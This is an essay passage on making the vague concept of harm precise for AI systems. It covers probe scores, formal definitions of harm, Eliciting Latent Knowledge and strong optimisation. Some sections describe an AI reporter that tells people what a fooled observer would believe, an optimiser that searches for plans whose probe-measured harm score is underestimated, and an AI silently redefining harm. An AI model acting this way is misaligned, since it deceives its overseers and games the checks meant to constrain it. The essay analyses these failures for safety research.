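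List and colleagues prove that supervaluationism is the only rule that meets five conditions. The rule must work for any combination of consistent and complete verdicts from the perspectives, accept whatever follows logically from what it accepts, and adopt the shared verdicts when all perspectives agree on everything. Its verdict on each statement must depend only on the perspectives' verdicts on that statement, and every perspective must be able to make a difference.

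This is a good argument for supervaluationism when policies can disagree in many ways. It is weaker for a single scale of harm, where thresholds can't disagree in every possible pattern and majority voting is consistent. The theorem also takes the perspectives as given, but much of the dispute about harm is over which perspectives to admit.

### What does a probe's score mean?

A designer can't read the number for each case directly from a probe, because the spacing between a probe's scores can't be taken as a measure of degrees of truth. Many probes turn their weighted sum, s, into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ). Sums of −0.41, 0.62 and 2.2 give the three scores in the table. If we doubled the probe's weights and offset, it would rank every text in the same order, but the scores would become 0.31, 0.78 and 0.99. The middle case would now be above all three thresholds,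 even though its text was the same. The size of the weights, and therefore the spacing between scores, depends partly on how strongly training penalizes large weights.

The score isn't automatically a probability either. Suppose half of the training texts were harmful, and 90% of those that scored 0.9 were harmful. If only one text in a thousand is harmful where the system is used, and the texts are otherwise similar, a text that scores 0.9 has about a 0.9% chance of being harmful. Researchers can correct for this if they know how common harm is where the system is used. But they check the correction against labels, and for a borderline case the labels record only what the labellers decided.

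A middling score can also have two different causes, and the score alone doesn't show which one applies. One text might describe posting an envelope that contains either poison or sugar, while another contains a mild insult. Knowing what was in the envelope would settle the first case, but more information wouldn't settle the second. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) makes a similar distinction between normative uncertainty, where the system has something left to learn, and normative indeterminacy, where people have no agreed standard for it to learn.

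### When is there more harm?

A system that can't avoid all harm has to compare amounts of harm. Linguists including Roger Schwarzschild, Alexis Wellwood, Alan Bale and David Barner have studied which measures "more" can use. The measure has to be greater for a whole than for a part of it. "More water" can refer to volume or weight, because half the water in a glass has less of both, but not to temperature, because half the water is just as warm.

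Many measures of harm meet this requirement. Suppose one policy causes a million harms of size 0.001 and another causes a single harm of size 500. The first policy is worse if we add up the harms (1,000 against 500), but the second is far worse if we compare only the largest harm from each (0.001 against 500).

Strictly speaking, the size of the largest harm doesn't measure "more harm", because a broken leg and a bruise together would score no higher than the broken leg alone. Other measures avoid this problem and still give severe harms extra weight. For example, squaring each harm before adding gives 1 for the million small harms and 250,000 for the large one.

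That solution depends on what counts as one harm. If we divided the large harm into 500,000 successive harms of size 0.001, as one might divide a long illness into moments, the sum of the squares would be only 0.5, and the million small harms would be worse. A plain sum would stay at 500 however finely we divided the illness. Harm has no stable units, so a designer who wants to give severe harms extra weight must first decide how to count harms.

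### Comparing what happened with what could have happened

The size of a single harm also needs a definition. A common proposal is that something harms people if they would have been better off without it. The philosopher Ben Bradley describes two serious problems for this proposal. Suppose Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball would have killed him. He would have been no better off without the heart attack, so by this definition it didn't harm him. The definition also implies that Batman harms Robin if he considers giving him golf clubs but decides to keep them. Bradley concludes that the notion of harm is a "Frankensteinian jumble" that philosophers should replace.

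Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, try to rescue it with a default, d, which is the level of well-being that the person could reasonably expect. Let u(o) be how good the actual outcome, o, is for the person. An act harms the person if it meets two conditions:

- The outcome is worse than the default: u(o) < d.
- Doing this act instead of some alternative caused o instead of a better outcome, o′, so u(o) < u(o′).

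The test for causation allows some facts to stay fixed when we imagine the alternative. In Batman's case, we hold fixed the fact that the cannonball didn't kill him. Without the heart attack he would then have lived, so the heart attack harmed him. Robin had no reason to expect golf clubs, so his default is not having them, and Batman didn't harm him by not giving him any. If Batman had bought him a set every season for years, Robin's default would be having them, and not giving him a set would count as harm.

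In a second paper, *Quantifying Harm* (2022), the same researchers measure the amount of harm as

max(0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o)),

using the alternative that makes this largest. Suppose a restaurant bill is $100, the usual tip is $20, and Alice has only $5 with her. If each dollar is worth 0.01 to the waiter, the default is 0.20 and the best she can do is 0.05. If she leaves $1, the harm is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04. If she leaves $5, there is none.

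The formula is exact, but it relies on a default that is often imprecise. Beckers and colleagues accept that people who disagree about whether euthanasia harms a patient may be disagreeing about the default, and they regard this flexibility as an advantage. But the choice of default can reverse a decision. In one of their examples, a drug keeps a patient stable at a well-being of 0.5, while surgery either restores full health, worth 1, or kills the patient, worth 0. If the risk of death is 1%, the formula gives surgery an expected harm of 0.005 whether the default is full health or the patient's present condition. The drug's expected harm is 0.495 if the default is full health, so surgery is less harmful, but it falls to zero if the default is the patient's present condition, and surgery becomes the more harmful option.

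Verdicts about harm also depend on which alternatives count. Suppose Bob's self-driving car is eight seconds from hitting a stationary car, and he would need ten seconds to take over. His car steers into a fence, which injures him less than the collision would have. If the only alternative was to do nothing, the car harmed Bob but prevented something worse, so Beckers and colleagues don't count it as "strict harm". Bob says he could have avoided both the fence and the stationary car if his car had alerted him. If he is right and that option counts, the car did strictly harm him.

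Another exact definition of harm, from *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022), gives different numbers for the same facts. It compares an act with a default action instead of a default level of well-being. Suppose half of the patients with a disease die if untreated. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Both leave 80% of patients alive. If the default action is no treatment, the first treatment harms nobody and the second harms 10%. Beckers and colleagues take being cured as the default and also compare the treatments with each other, which gives harm rates of 16% and 20%. They object that under Richens, Beard and Thompson's definition, a hospital that treated nobody would harm nobody.

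Adding these amounts across people brings back the problem of the million small harms. The philosopher Alastair Norcross asks whether one premature death is worse than moderate headaches for five million people. He says most people think it is, and would still think so if there were more headaches. But if each headache adds some harm to the total, enough headaches will eventually add up to more harm than the death.

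Beckers and colleagues suggest adding a fixed penalty when a policy harms an identifiable group, even a single person, much more than it harms the population on average. In the earlier example, a penalty of more than 500 would make the one large harm worse than the million small ones. Somebody still has to choose the penalty and the groups it protects. The formal definitions don't remove the vagueness of harm, but they show what people have to choose to make it precise: a default, a set of alternatives, a scale of well-being and a rule for adding up harms.

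### Does the system need an answer for every case?

An AI system may not need a crisp concept of harm if people can keep it away from unclear cases. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) develop a version of this idea in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of it predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan, and people choose plans whose predicted pictures look good. But a thief could replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with the camera, and the picture would look the same. The predictor may still contain the information that the diamond is gone. The problem is to train a "reporter" that reveals it.

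People can train the reporter on situations they fully understand, but two very different reporters would do equally well. One translates what the predictor has computed into human terms. The other outputs what a person watching the video would believe, so it would report that the diamond is safe whenever the video would fool a person into thinking so.

Christiano and colleagues look for training methods that reliably produce the first kind of reporter, but they require correct answers only to unambiguous questions. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake, the reporter's answer must reveal the swap. If somebody replaces the diamond's atoms one at a time over many years, the reporter may answer either yes or no when asked whether it is the same diamond. They think this narrow goal may be enough for safety, because people can answer the difficult questions about what they value later if AI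 systems keep them safe and give them room to become wiser. They also think that something has already gone wrong if it becomes unclear whether people are alive, healthy and happy.

They also show how to replace some unclear questions with clear ones. Suppose someone replaces a chair piece by piece within a minute. It may be unclear whether it is still the same chair, but anyone who says it looks the same because nothing happened to it is plainly wrong. The same approach could help with harm. People may disagree about whether a sales assistant's pressure harmed a customer but agree that the assistant hid a fee.

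The approach is most convincing for conditions that a system can stay far from, such as people being dead or locked up. It is less helpful for everyday harms. A doctor, a newspaper or a content filter deals with borderline cases all the time, and treating each one as a sign of disaster would make their work impossible.

### What happens under strong optimisation?

Even if unclear cases are rare in ordinary life, they may be common among the plans a powerful AI selects. Suppose an AI can choose from 1,000 plans whose harm scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and more harmful plans are more profitable. About 200 of them are borderline by the thresholds used earlier, so a random choice has about a one in five chance of being borderline. But an AI that maximizes profit while keeping the harm score below 0.7 will always choose a borderline plan, with a score just under 0.7.

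The designer could use the strictest threshold and allow only plans that score below 0.5, which are harmless on every sharpening. The AI would then choose a plan just below 0.5, where a small error in the score matters. Suppose 1,000 other plans have a true score of 0.65, and a probe measures scores with typical errors of 0.1. About 67 of these plans will appear to be below 0.5. A plan picked at random is unlikely to be one of them, but an AI that searches all 1,000 for profit can find them. A safety margin below 0.5 would help, although a wider search could find rarer and larger errors.

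Christiano and colleagues can reply that the AI should reject plans whose harmfulness is unclear as well as those that are clearly harmful. That works when there are plenty of clearly acceptable plans and the reporter can recognize unclear ones. It is harder to apply when harm builds up gradually. In one of their examples, a person watches a ten-second advertisement that a brilliant marketer carefully chose, and five years later decides to devote their life to making paperclips. Nothing in between looks wrong to them. As in the paradox about childhood, each day's change can seem too small to count as harm even though the total is enormous.

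They accept that narrow questioning wouldn't reveal such manipulation. They plan to rely on it being rare unless somebody selects actions very carefully to bring it about. The plan therefore depends on preventing the AI from selecting actions in this way, which strong optimisation for the wrong goal might lead it to do.

### When the categories change

Restricting a system to clear cases also works only if those cases stay clear when the AI describes the world differently, as they often will. Christiano and colleagues imagine people who blame flu on miasma, or bad air, and an AI that knows about viruses. The people's concept is mistaken, but it still has some clear applications. If a virus makes ten guests ill after a party, the AI could reasonably report miasma, since the virus is a real cause of the pattern that people use the word for. If someone poisoned the guests, the AI shouldn't report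 miasma.

In other cases, there is no existing answer to translate. Redefining a category in terms of smaller parts can itself decide a question of value, as the ontology-identification examples of carbon-14 and chimpanzees suggest. An AI that redefined harm as damage to cells would count a haircut as harmless and a vaccination as slightly harmful, and it would miss humiliation. No measurement could show that this definition was wrong, because the dispute is about what matters.

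Christiano and colleagues set most borderline cases aside. That is sensible for early research, but a system in use could turn a borderline case into a clear one by adopting a new definition. Its designers could guard against this by requiring any new definition to preserve the old clear cases and to leave new kinds of case borderline until people have decided about them. People would still have to work out what to decide, but the rule would stop the AI from making the decision unnoticed.

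### Abstain, ask or act on agreement

A system that meets a borderline case could abstain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a borderline seaworthy ferry, whose owner isn't entitled to believe that it is seaworthy. But withholding that belief doesn't settle what to do with the ferry. Keeping it in port is cautious on an ordinary day but may be wrong if people are drowning. Abstaining is useful only if designers have specified what the system will do instead and checked that this is acceptable.

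The system could also ask. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued that AI systems should treat human values as uncertain rather than fully specified. *Admissibility Alignment* (2026) traces this idea through "assistance games", in which a system must act with incomplete information about what people prefer. Asking works well when somebody knows the answer, as with the contents of the envelope. It also works when somebody is entitled to decide. For example, the patient choosing between the drug and surgery can say whether their present condition is good enough, which settles the default.

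One answer can settle many cases. If people decide that the insult at 0.65 is harmful, the threshold of 0.7 is no longer admissible, so every case above 0.65 is harmful too. A case at 0.55 remains borderline. But when a question concerns a whole community, there may be no single person who can answer it, and those affected may disagree. Dobbe and colleagues argue that a system can't learn a consensus that doesn't exist, so developers need to give people ways to deliberate and to object to the standard itself.

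The remaining option is for the system to act only when every way of making the value precise gives the same answer. This can work even if nobody has settled how to measure harm. If a factory has two leaks and can repair one at no cost, the repair leaves less harm on any measure that counts part of a harm as less than the whole. Different measures give different answers for the drug and the surgery, and for the million small harms and the large one, so there the system has to ask or fall back on a rule that people chose in advance.

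The self-driving car example shows why a system may need more than one of these options. The car can't wait for Bob's answer, because he needs ten seconds and it has eight. If it abstains, it hits the stationary car. But if its only choices are to steer into the fence or do nothing, steering into the fence is better for Bob on any reasonable scale of well-being. The self-driving car can act on that comparison even if Bob and the manufacturer never agree on whether it harmed him.
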